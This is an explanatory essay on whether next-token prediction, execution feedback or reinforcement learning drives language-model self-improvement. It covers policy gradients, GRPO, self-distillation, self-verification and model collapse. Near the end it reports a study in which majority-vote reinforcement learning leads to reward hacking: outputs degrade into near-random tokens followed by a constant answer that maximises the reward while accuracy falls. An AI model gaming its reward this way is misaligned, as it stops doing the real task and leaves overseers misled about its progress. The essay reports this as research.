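# Is next-token prediction enough for a language model to keep improving itself, or does it need execution feedback or reinforcement learning?

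## The next-token objective, the added signals and the question

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. During pretraining, it learns by next-token prediction from a very large body of existing writing, such as web pages and public code. At each point in the text, training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token, or piece of text, that comes next. The result is called a base model. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which makes the model's own attempts more or less likely according to a score.

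Self-improvement here means that a language model produces some of the data used to train its next version. For example, a model might write ten thousand programs, and its developers might then train it on them. The question is whether next-token prediction is enough to make each new version better than the last, or whether training also needs outside signals, such as the results of running the programs or a reward for the ones that work. The answer affects how fast AI capabilities can grow, because a model can easily produce more text, while outside signals take computing time and human effort.

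Programming is convenient for studying this, since a computer can run a program and check the result. Researchers do the same kind of work in other subjects where results are easy to check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% measure improvement against something a machine can check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical target.

### Tokens, loss and a gradient step

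A token is the unit of text that a model reads and produces, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Code contains many runs of spaces, so they gave Codex extra tokens for these runs, which let it represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

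Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of that product:

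$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss depends only on these probabilities. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and gradient descent takes a small step downhill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla_\theta L$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This step makes the text slightly more probable under the model.

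Codex was trained this way on 100 billion tokens. Its loss on code it wasn't trained on fell smoothly with model size, by roughly a quarter for each tenfold increase in parameters.

### What running a program adds

A low loss doesn't guarantee a working program, because one wrong character can break a program while barely changing the probability of the file. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they scored Codex's programs by their textual similarity to a reference solution. Programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher than programs that behaved identically.

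Execution feedback is the information a computer returns when it runs a program, such as a pass or fail result, an error message, the output, or the values of variables during the run. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a model's output, and the usual verifier for code is a test suite. Tests check only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass. Verifier precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

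To measure Codex, its developers wrote 164 programming problems by hand, the HumanEval set, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts solves. Drawing exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy figure, so they drew $n=200$ for each problem, counted the number $c$ that passed, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

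The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ without replacement all fail. Computing $1-(1-\hat p)^k$ from the observed success rate $\hat p=c/n$ instead gives a biased estimate. With one success in 200 attempts and $k=100$, this formula gives 0.39, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.5.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. On three example problems in the paper, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Codex would almost always fail the third problem at pass@1, but a few hundred samples would probably include a correct program. Coverage refers to whether a correct answer is likely enough under the model to appear in a feasible number of samples.

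The same work also shows how much information the tests provide. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of problems in one attempt. When the developers drew a hundred samples per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they used the unit tests to choose the sample instead, it solved 77.5%. So for about four in ten of the problems where at least one sample was correct, choosing by the model's own probabilities gave a wrong program.

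### Why unfiltered samples give no push on average

Suppose now that developers train a model on its own output and change nothing: they sample answers exactly according to the model's probabilities, keep all of them, and apply the next-token loss. What happens follows from the fact that probabilities sum to 1. For every setting of the parameters,

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=1$$

where $y$ runs over all possible answers. The right-hand side is a constant, so its gradient is zero, and the gradient of the left-hand side must be zero as well: $\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Substituting,

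$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

A next-token training step on $y$ moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which makes $y$ more likely. This vector averages to zero over samples from the model's own distribution. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the introduction to policy optimisation in its Spinning Up tutorial, calls this result the expected grad-log-prob lemma and bases most of the theory of policy gradients on it.

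The result holds only on average, and the gradient from any finite batch is slightly off zero because of noise. *Cord* (2026) works this out for a different type of language model under a constant reward, which treats every sample alike. The expected gradient is zero, but the expected squared size of the actual gradient is positive and inversely proportional to the number of samples. This noise can still do damage over many rounds. An answer that happens to be missing from one round's samples loses probability, so it is more likely to be missing from the next. This is one route to model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output lose rare content and then quality.

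### A reward turns zero into the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that scores each answer, and tries to raise the average reward of the model's own samples. In the vocabulary of RL the model is a policy. The gradient of the average reward follows from the same logarithm rule:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

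This is the policy gradient, which is the earlier expression that equaled zero, now with a reward inside it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the reward as weighting a direction that makes the sampled response more likely. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The zero result also explains a standard refinement. Because the unweighted pushes cancel, developers can subtract any fixed number, a baseline, from every reward without altering the expected gradient, and a good choice reduces the noise. Proximal policy optimisation, an older RL method, computes its baseline with a second network about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt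 and scores each against the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a model makes five attempts at a program and one passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4, so the successful attempt gets a weight of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely and the failures less likely. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and penalises distance from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* reports that this method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, using 64 sampled answers per question and a learned reward model to score them.

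If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the group contributes nothing. Coverage is therefore a practical constraint on RL. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.005, about 73% of groups of 64 answers will contain no correct answer, and GRPO learns nothing about the problem from those groups.

Filtered self-training is simpler. Developers sample the model's outputs, keep those that a verifier accepts, and fine-tune on them with the ordinary next-token loss. This is equivalent to setting the reward in the formula above to 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for the rest. Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning are therefore closely related. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes RL on language models as guess-and-check, in which the model guesses, a reward function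 scores the guesses, and training applies a next-token loss that weights each sequence by its reward.

OpenAI warns that the reward-weighted expression still differs from an ordinary loss. An ordinary loss is defined on a fixed set of data, and a lower value means a better fit. The reward-weighted expression has the right gradient only for samples freshly drawn from the current model. After one step changes the parameters, the samples are out of date, and a falling "loss" no longer indicates whether the average reward is rising.

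### Two programs

In a toy example, a model can answer a prompt with only two programs, a correct one with probability $p=0.2$ and a wrong one with probability 0.8. A single parameter $\theta$ sets $p$ through $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p=0.8$ for the correct program and $-p=-0.2$ for the wrong one.

If the model is trained on everything it writes, the expected push is $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times(-0.2)=0$. Training to convergence on a fixed batch does not help either, because the best fit is the proportion of correct programs in that batch. This proportion is 0.2 on average, with a sampling error of about 0.04 for a batch of a hundred.

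If we now run the programs and give a reward of 1 only to the correct one, the wrong program drops out of the sum and the expected push is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves $p$ from 0.2 to about 0.227. Retraining to convergence on the accepted samples moves $p$ to 1, since they contain only the correct program. The loss is the same with or without running the programs, so the difference comes entirely from one bit per sample, which records whether it was accepted or rejected.

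The gain is smaller with a poor verifier, such as a flaky test that accepts the wrong program one time in four. Correct and wrong programs then make up equal parts of the accepted samples (0.2 against $0.8\times0.25=0.2$), so verifier precision is 0.5 and retraining to convergence raises $p$ to 0.5. A second round raises it to 0.8, and a third to 0.94. More rounds help only because the test's errors are random. If the tests always accept the wrong program, because they never try the input on which it breaks, the filter removes nothing and $p$ stays at 0.2 however many rounds are run.

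### Ways out of the zero

The derivation assumes that the samples follow the model's own distribution, that developers keep every sample and weight them all equally, and that the model wrote every token it trains on. If any of these assumptions fails, training can shift the model in a definite direction.

- Developers can sample differently. Lowering the temperature, a setting that exaggerates the differences between probabilities, is the usual way. At a temperature of 0.5 the model's probabilities are squared and rescaled, so a correct program at 0.6 appears 69% of the time, and training on those samples pulls the model towards that figure. The correct program at 0.2 would fall to 6%. This is sharpening: it moves probability towards outputs that already have most of it, without outside information, and it helps only where the model already leans the right way.
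- They can filter, as in the toy case, and fine-tune on what the verifier accepts.
- They can reward, which allows graded scores and negative weights as well as a plain yes or no.
- They can train on new observations from an environment. When a model writes a program and an interpreter prints the result, the printed text did not come from the model's distribution. Next-token prediction on it gives a non-zero push on average unless the model already predicts the interpreter perfectly. No reward is necessary, and a failed program can be as informative as a successful one.

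The last item needs a qualification for agents, systems in which a model acts over many steps and receives responses. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) shows that the zero result also holds for these interactions, because the environment's behaviour does not depend directly on the model's parameters. But the sum in that result covers only the model's own actions. Training on an agent's unfiltered actions gives zero on average, while the environment's responses add something new if the loss includes them.

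### Three questions in one

"Is next-token prediction enough?" runs together three questions, and people who appear to disagree are often answering different ones.

Filtered self-training suggests that, at least in simple cases, a model given the right texts can acquire the ability in question just by raising their probability. This would mean that the next-token loss itself is not the obstacle.

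Is the usual data, meaning existing human text and perhaps the model's own unchecked output, enough for a model to keep improving itself? The zero result applies here because unchecked output adds no information that was not already in the model.

Open-ended self-improvement continues for many rounds, each building on the last, without new human-made data or an early plateau. A gain in one round does not show that improvement will continue. In the toy case, the push from the reward is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1, so a problem the model almost always solves provides almost no further training signal. To keep improving, the model needs new problems that are hard enough to be worth solving but still within its coverage, and a verifier that can judge its solutions.

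Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting internet text can require more intelligence than its writers had. For example, there is probably a list online that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The person who made it could simply multiply the primes, but a model predicting the text from left to right has to factor the product, which is very hard for large numbers. Likewise, the results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment showed, and a perfect predictor would have to know this in advance. A model could therefore keep lowering its loss even after it had far surpassed human ability.

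Commenters under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted that conclusion but attacked the reasoning around it, above all the claim that the training task is harder than being a human. In one exchange, they concluded that the lowest possible loss is little guide to what a particular network will reach. The argument shows only that the incentive does not run out. It also concerns text that reflects a complicated world, whereas a model's own samples come only from the model, which is already their best possible predictor. Yudkowsky's primes suggest a way to make generated text harder to predict. A model chooses two primes, a computer multiplies them, and the text gives the product first. The resulting text is harder to predict than it was to produce, and it no longer follows the model's own distribution.

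*CWM* (2025), the report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team on its Code World Model, addresses the second question. Pretraining normally treats code like any other text, line by line from top to bottom, and the team writes, "We think this is not sufficient". In its view, mastering programming requires knowing what code does when executed as well as what it looks like, including how a line changes the local variables and how an edit in one file alters the overall output. The team offers this as a premise, and it may be overstated, since public code comes with tests and worked examples that record some behaviour. To address the problem, the team trained its model to predict records of programs as they ran, and added reinforcement learning later. Its criticism therefore applies to static code as training data rather than to next-token prediction.

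Silver and Sutton (2025), both prominent reinforcement learning researchers, make the broadest argument that human data is not enough in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably cannot go beyond them in many important areas. The supply of high-quality human data is running out, they say, and new theorems and technologies are by definition absent from it. They also expect a stronger model to soon outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data. The data has to improve as the agent improves, which requires the agent to act and observe the consequences. Their main example is AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. They also call for grounded rewards, which come from the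 environment rather than from a human expert's opinion of an action, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton again called for experiential rather than static data a few months later.

Silver and Sutton's essay is a manifesto, and it gives no measurement to support its claim that progress from human data is "demonstrably slowing". AlphaProof also had a perfect verifier, which most programming tasks lack. But the essay is more compatible with next-token prediction than it first appears. It defines an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, by any means of adaptation, so fine-tuning on programs that passed their tests would qualify. Silver and Sutton rule out a data source that involves nothing outside the model and the human record.

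There is less evidence on the third question. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed, external standard. They call a system "open-ended" only if it also changes the criteria by which it counts as better, however many productive rounds it completes. Across the surveyed papers, demonstrated improvement is stronger where the check is stronger, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. *MetaRSI / RSI2* adds that the improvement procedure is almost always a fixed program, so it stays the same while the system changes from round to round.

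## Training on unchecked output: Apple's self-distillation and what repetition does

Training a model on its own unfiltered samples leaves it unchanged on average only if the samples are drawn exactly according to its own probabilities. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (April 2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple used sampling settings that altered those probabilities. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions with the ordinary next-token loss. They call this simple self-distillation. They ran none of the programs, and their only filter removed empty answers and one-line stubs. The method also uses no reference solutions, stronger teacher model or reward.

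The group altered the temperature and truncation settings. Truncation prevents the model from choosing unlikely tokens. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most probable tokens at each position, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the group sampled at a temperature of 1.6, with $k=20$ and $p=0.8$. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, the opposite of the usual low-temperature sampling. Truncation then removes most of the bad tokens that the higher temperature makes more likely.

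The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition problems from February to May 2025. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and its pass@5 on the hard problems rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. The other five models also improved, though most by much less. The last column gives pass@1 on LiveCodeBench v5, an older set of 374 problems.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@5 (%) | pass@5, hard problems (%) | pass@1, older set (%) |
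|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 31.1 → 54.1 | 45.8 → 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 16.5 → 34.1 | 34.3 → 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 0.8 → 3.3 | 12.7 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 45.8 → 53.1 | 59.6 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 59.7 → 65.8 | 69.1 → 69.9 |
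| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 73.7 → 77.7 | 67.6 → 70.7 |

The smaller gains are hard to tell from noise. One problem on the newer set is worth 0.76 points, so the larger thinking model's gain there equals about three problems. On the older set it gained less than a point. Zhang and colleagues also explored temperature settings on the newer set, which may have inflated the scores there. But the two Qwen instruct models gained 8.5 and 11.4 points on the older set, which is too much for luck or tuning to explain.

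All six models had already gone through post-training, which taught the instruct models to follow instructions and the thinking models to reason at length before answering. Zhang and colleagues call them base models only because the experiment started from them. Earlier supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning may have produced the ability that self-distillation then brought out, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining alone is enough. It also covers a single round of self-distillation, using problems written by people.

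Some of the smaller models got worse at other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a set of shell-scripting problems. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, often because it wrote a block of code when the answer should have been a number. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on most of these tests.

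### Forks and locks

Adjusting the sampling temperature without any training did not match the gain from self-distillation. Zhang and colleagues ran the original models at many temperatures, since the method works by changing how a model samples. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, and the fine-tuned version beat the best of these scores by 11.8 points. The margin was 5.8 points for the smaller instruct model, and 2.2 and 1.1 points for the two Qwen thinking models.

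The paper gives no such margin for GPT-OSS-20B. The model's baseline ran without truncation, while the fine-tuned version ran with it, so some of the 5.3-point gain may come from the test settings.

Their explanation for the gap starts from two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, only one token is correct. After `if n ==`, for example, the context usually determines the next value, but many wrong tokens still have some probability. At a fork, several continuations are reasonable, such as opening a function with a loop or with a recursive call. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but also limits variety at forks, because the model keeps choosing the most probable approach even when another would work. A high temperature allows more variety at forks but makes errors at locks more likely. The same temperature applies to the whole program, so any setting is a compromise.

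Training can affect the two kinds of position differently. At a lock, truncation leaves one or two tokens, and the model learns to give them nearly all the probability. At a fork, several tokens survive truncation, and the model learns from the high-temperature samples to spread probability more evenly among them. A higher temperature at test time can then add variety at the forks without causing many errors at the locks.

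The paper quantifies this with a small artificial model. To succeed, the model has to choose one of two good openings, then pass one fork and three locks. At each lock the correct token has probability 0.75, so ordinary sampling passes all three 42% of the time. Self-distillation raises that probability to 0.948, and the chance of passing all three locks to 85%. The best temperature for the whole task rises from 0.64 to 2.09, and the success rate at the best temperature rises from 8.3% to 13.8%. At the fork, the correct token is only the model's second choice, and its share rises from 17.8% to 22.9%.

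No fixed sampling rule could do this to the original model. Temperature scales the gaps between log-probabilities by the same factor at every position. Truncation only removes the lowest-ranked tokens, so keeping a useful token in fourth place means keeping the three above it. Fine-tuning changes both the ranking and the gaps.

### How changed sampling avoids the zero

Zhang and colleagues derive the same zero result for samples drawn at a temperature of 1 without truncation. What happens otherwise is easiest to see at a single position. The network gives every token $v$ a score $z(v)$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_\theta(v)$. If the training samples follow some distribution $q$, the slope of the expected loss with respect to each score is

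$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z(v)}=p_\theta(v)-q(v)$$

With unchanged sampling, $q$ equals $p_\theta$ and every slope is zero. Suppose truncation at a lock keeps only the leading token, which had probability 0.75. Then $q$ is 1 for that token and 0 for all the others. The slope for the leading token is $0.75-1=-0.25$, so gradient descent raises its score. Every other token has a slope equal to its own probability, so gradient descent lowers its score. These updates continue as long as the other tokens have any probability left.

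This formula does not depend on whether a token is correct. In the toy model, the most probable opening token is wrong, and self-distillation raised its probability from 32.9% to 40.6%, because all the remaining tokens gain probability from the excluded ones. The method helps to the extent that a model's unlikely tokens are mostly mistakes. This is probably true of a competent model writing code, but may not be true of a poor one. Llama, the weakest of the six models, solved almost none of the hard problems before or after self-distillation.

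Zhang and colleagues then tried the method on deliberately bad data. They sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2 with no truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. Many others began sensibly but broke down into a mixture of languages. Fine-tuning on this data still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%, as long as they used truncation when testing. Correct programs in the training data are therefore very unlikely to be the main source of the gain.

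The theory doesn't fully explain this result either. It predicts that without truncation, a perfectly trained copy would behave like the original model at a higher temperature, yet the original scored no higher than 43.5% at any temperature in the paper's sweep. Either the sweep stopped at too low a temperature, or training on the noise had an effect that the theory leaves out.

### Sharpening: what a model can gain from itself

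Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the premise that self-improvement cannot create information that is not already in the model. They propose that it can still help through sharpening, which they define as any process that makes a model more likely to give responses with a higher self-reward. The self-reward is a score computed from the model itself, such as the log-probability of the whole response. Sharpening improves performance when the responses with the highest self-reward are also the best ones.

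In the earlier example with two possible programs, squaring and rescaling the probabilities raised the correct program's probability from 0.6 to 0.69, or lowered it from 0.2 to 0.06. If developers train the model to match the new probabilities and repeat the process, the 0.69 rises to 0.84 and then to 0.96, while the 0.06 falls to 0.004. With only two programs, repetition eventually gives nearly all the probability to whichever one started above 0.5.

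The correct answer doesn't need a majority. Suppose it has probability 0.2 and the remaining 0.8 is spread over forty different wrong answers at 0.02 each. Squaring raises the correct answer to 0.71 because it was already the most likely single answer. Real mistakes are often scattered like this, which may be why self-training works as often as it does, but it fails when one wrong answer is more likely than the correct one.

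Sharpening single tokens can favor a different answer than sharpening whole answers. Suppose a model opens with token A 60% of the time and then splits evenly among ten continuations, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. It opens with B the other 40% of the time and then finishes the same way in 90% of cases, so that answer has probability 0.36. Choosing the most likely token at each step leads to A, although the most likely complete answer begins with B. Low-temperature sampling works token by token, so Huang and colleagues treat it as a rough substitute for sharpening whole answers. There are too many possible answers to score them all, so power sampling approximates whole-answer sharpening by using extra computation on each question, without training. Self-training does the extra computation once and stores the result in the model's parameters.

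This explains how a model can improve without learning anything from outside. The model may already give its highest score to a good answer but rarely produce that answer when sampled. Training on such answers normally requires coverage, meaning that the model produces them at least occasionally, because developers can't select an answer that never appears. Huang and colleagues find that online exploration, which keeps drawing new samples as the model changes during training, can avoid this requirement. But the target still comes from the model's own scores, so exploration can't correct scores that rank a wrong answer above a right one.

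Apple's method only partly sharpens the model's distribution. Truncation sharpens it by moving probability towards tokens the model already ranks highly, but a temperature of 1.6 flattens the distribution over the remaining tokens. This flattening may be why pass@5 rose more than pass@1 for all four Qwen models, since sharpening alone would tend to make the five attempts more alike. Five attempts are too few to show whether the trained model can solve any problem that the original model would have missed in hundreds of samples.

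### When unchecked training makes a model worse

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, ran a similar experiment and got the opposite result on code. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions to 9,168 programming questions, and its pass@1 fell from 45.1% to 43.0% on LiveCodeBench v5 and from 37.5% to 36.4% on v6. The same procedure improved the model's scores in mathematics and science, from 59.3% to 62.3% on the 2026 AIME and from 50.8% to 56.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

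The drops are small, but they show that Apple's gain isn't automatic. The sampling settings are the most likely reason for the difference. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and with $p=0.95$, ordinary settings that stay close to the model's own distribution, so the theory predicts only a weak training signal. They also used an earlier version of the model and a peak learning rate four times as high. When the signal is weak, larger steps make noise more likely to do harm. Running both recipes on the same model would settle the matter, but nobody has done so yet.

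Lee and Liang's main proposal is to have the model check its own work before training on it. For each question the model writes up to eight solutions. It then judges each solution in three stages:

- It guesses from the solution alone what the question was, and compares the guess with the real question.
- It looks for factual and logical errors.
- It decides whether the solution is complete and correct.

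Each stage runs five times, and one negative verdict rejects the solution. The model then trains on the first accepted solution to each question. No program runs at any point, and the model that wrote the solution also judges it.

With this filter, Qwen3-4B reached 49.0% and 41.9% on the two programming sets, an average gain of 4.2 points over the original model. (Lee and Liang's abstract gives 8.3 points for code, but that figure is the sum of the two gains.) The average gain was 8.4 points in mathematics and 5.6 in science. Compared with Qwen3-4B's programming gain, an 8-billion-parameter model's was similar, at 5.0 points, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's was about half as large.

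The details of the check made a difference. When the check was only a plain question about whether the solution was correct, also asked five times, the average gain in mathematics was 4.9 points. Keeping every accepted solution instead of only the first also gave a gain of 4.9 points, perhaps because easy questions then filled the training data. Weak checking wasn't reliably better than none. With four solutions per question and one run of each stage, the programming scores were 44.8% and 35.2%, both below the original model's. Differences of a point or two between these runs probably mean little.

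A model can filter itself usefully because judging an answer is often easier than producing it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a general framework in which a model verifies its outputs, filters or reweights them, and trains on the result. In the toy case with two programs, the model's verdict takes the place of the test suite. The training data improves as long as the verifier's precision is higher than the share of correct programs among the unfiltered samples. But the model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it judges as when it writes. If it misunderstands how a library function behaves, it will write the mistake and then approve it, whereas running the program would expose the mistake at once.

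### What happens over many rounds

None of these experiments repeats the process for long. The best-known worry about doing so is model collapse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, credit Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with showing that repeated training on unfiltered output shifts a model's distribution and makes parts of it disappear.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one program in 10,000 uses a certain technique, and developers sample 10,000 programs. The chance that none of them uses it is $(1-0.0001)^{10000}$, or about 37%. If each new model simply copies the frequencies in its training sample, a technique that is missing once never comes back. A technique that survives may become more or less common, and it can still vanish in the next round. After ten rounds, the chance that it has vanished is about 84%. Its expected frequency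 stays at one in 10,000, as the zero result implies, because the few runs in which it has become more common balance the many in which it has vanished. Real networks generalise and seldom give anything a probability of exactly zero, so they should lose rare content more slowly.

Yi and colleagues tested forty rounds, but on a model that draws handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 real images and then retrained it repeatedly on its own output. Without a filter, the digits degraded badly and lost variety. In another run, a separate network scored how real each image looked, and the researchers kept the top 10% for each digit. That run improved quickly and then levelled off. After forty rounds, the best filtered model reached 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A model trained on all 60,000 real images reached 17.56.

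The filtered model came close to that figure mainly because the judge had been trained on all 60,000 real images. Judges trained on fewer gave smaller gains, and with the weakest, performance plateaued early or declined. So the judge's accept-or-reject decisions were passing on to the model what the judge had learned from real data.

Their language experiment was shorter and had a milder result. A model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries, and the researchers filtered them by keeping the 12.5% that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Over fifteen rounds, the filtered model improved and then levelled off, while the unfiltered one stayed near its starting score. It didn't collapse, but it still failed to improve itself. The researchers always took the model's most likely token, which removes sampling noise, one of the causes of collapse. Fifteen rounds on one small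 model also can't rule out a later decline.

Yi and colleagues explain the plateau with a theorem about linear regression, a far simpler model than a neural network. The learner has an estimate $\hat\theta$ of some true parameters $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own belief $\theta_c$ about them, and it accepts data points that lie close enough to what this belief predicts. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the estimate and the verifier's belief after $k$ rounds of generating, filtering and refitting. Then

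$$D_k\le\rho^{2k}D_0+\text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the noise term goes to zero if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The estimate therefore moves towards the verifier's belief, and the truth $\theta^\star$ doesn't appear in the formula. A stricter verifier gets the learner there faster but leaves the destination unchanged. Without a verifier the average update leaves the estimate where it is, which is the counterpart of the zero gradient.

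A one-dimensional example shows why early gains can mislead. Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier is biased towards 1, and the model's first estimate is −2. Each round shrinks the distance between the estimate and 1 by a fifth. After five rounds the estimate is 0.02, which is almost right, but after ten it is 0.68, and it keeps moving towards 1. Someone who checked only at round five would conclude that the loop worked very well. The error approaches 1, half its original size, so a biased verifier can improve a poor model, but it can't support endless improvement.

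Yi and colleagues review several other ways to prevent collapse. One is to keep the data from earlier rounds, or to generate more in each round, so that chance losses matter less. Another is to mix in real data, though performance tends to decline if too little of it is fresh. A third is to change some of the tokens in the generated text before training. Accumulating generated data can keep the error bounded, but Yi and colleagues point out that in their setting it doesn't lead to convergence or lasting improvement, because no outside information enters the loop. For code, the obvious way to add information is to run the programs and keep those that work.

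### Reinforcement learning on majority votes

A reward adds no outside information if it comes from the model itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, on such a reward. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer counted as correct, and every solution that reached it earned a reward of 1. The reinforcement learning was otherwise standard and took the usual amount of compute.

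At first this worked about as well as using the true answers. The researchers trained on three collections of problems and tested on three other competition sets. For each training collection, the best version roughly doubled the starting model's average score. On two of the collections, it matched reinforcement learning with the true answers. On DAPO, the hardest collection, with about 17,400 problems, it reached 75% of the score that reinforcement learning with the true answers eventually achieved.

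On DAPO, the score peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the run with true answers kept improving slowly. The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell. The outputs had become strings of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the intended task. The reward was based on agreement among the model's own answers, so always giving the same answer earned the highest possible reward. Training on one of the easier collections led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

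Voting is a form of sharpening over final answers, and at the start it also benefits from mistakes being scattered. But over time the target shifts, because the votes change with the model and nothing checks them against the problem. Training on a test set of only 30 problems did not lead to collapse, because the model's 32 solutions to each problem soon all gave the same answer. They therefore earned the same reward, and the training signal disappeared.

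Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO. The first was to stop training early, which worked, and true answers for a sample of 1% of the problems were enough to find the right moment. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse, and the model was still improving after three passes through them. Selecting the easy problems by true accuracy or by how consistent the model's answers were made little difference. The third was to collect the votes once, from the original model, and keep them fixed. Training was then stable and reached about the same performance as with continually updated votes.

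That last result suggests that updating the votes contributed little, and that most of the gain was available from the original model's majority answers. Fixed votes act like the biased verifier in the regression theorem, because they can bring the model up to the level of its earlier version's majority answers but no further. The experiment also covers only mathematics, where answers are short enough to compare. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a vote on programs would have to compare what they do, and the simplest way to do that is to run them.

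## Running the programs first: self-written puzzles in 2022 and game projects in 2026

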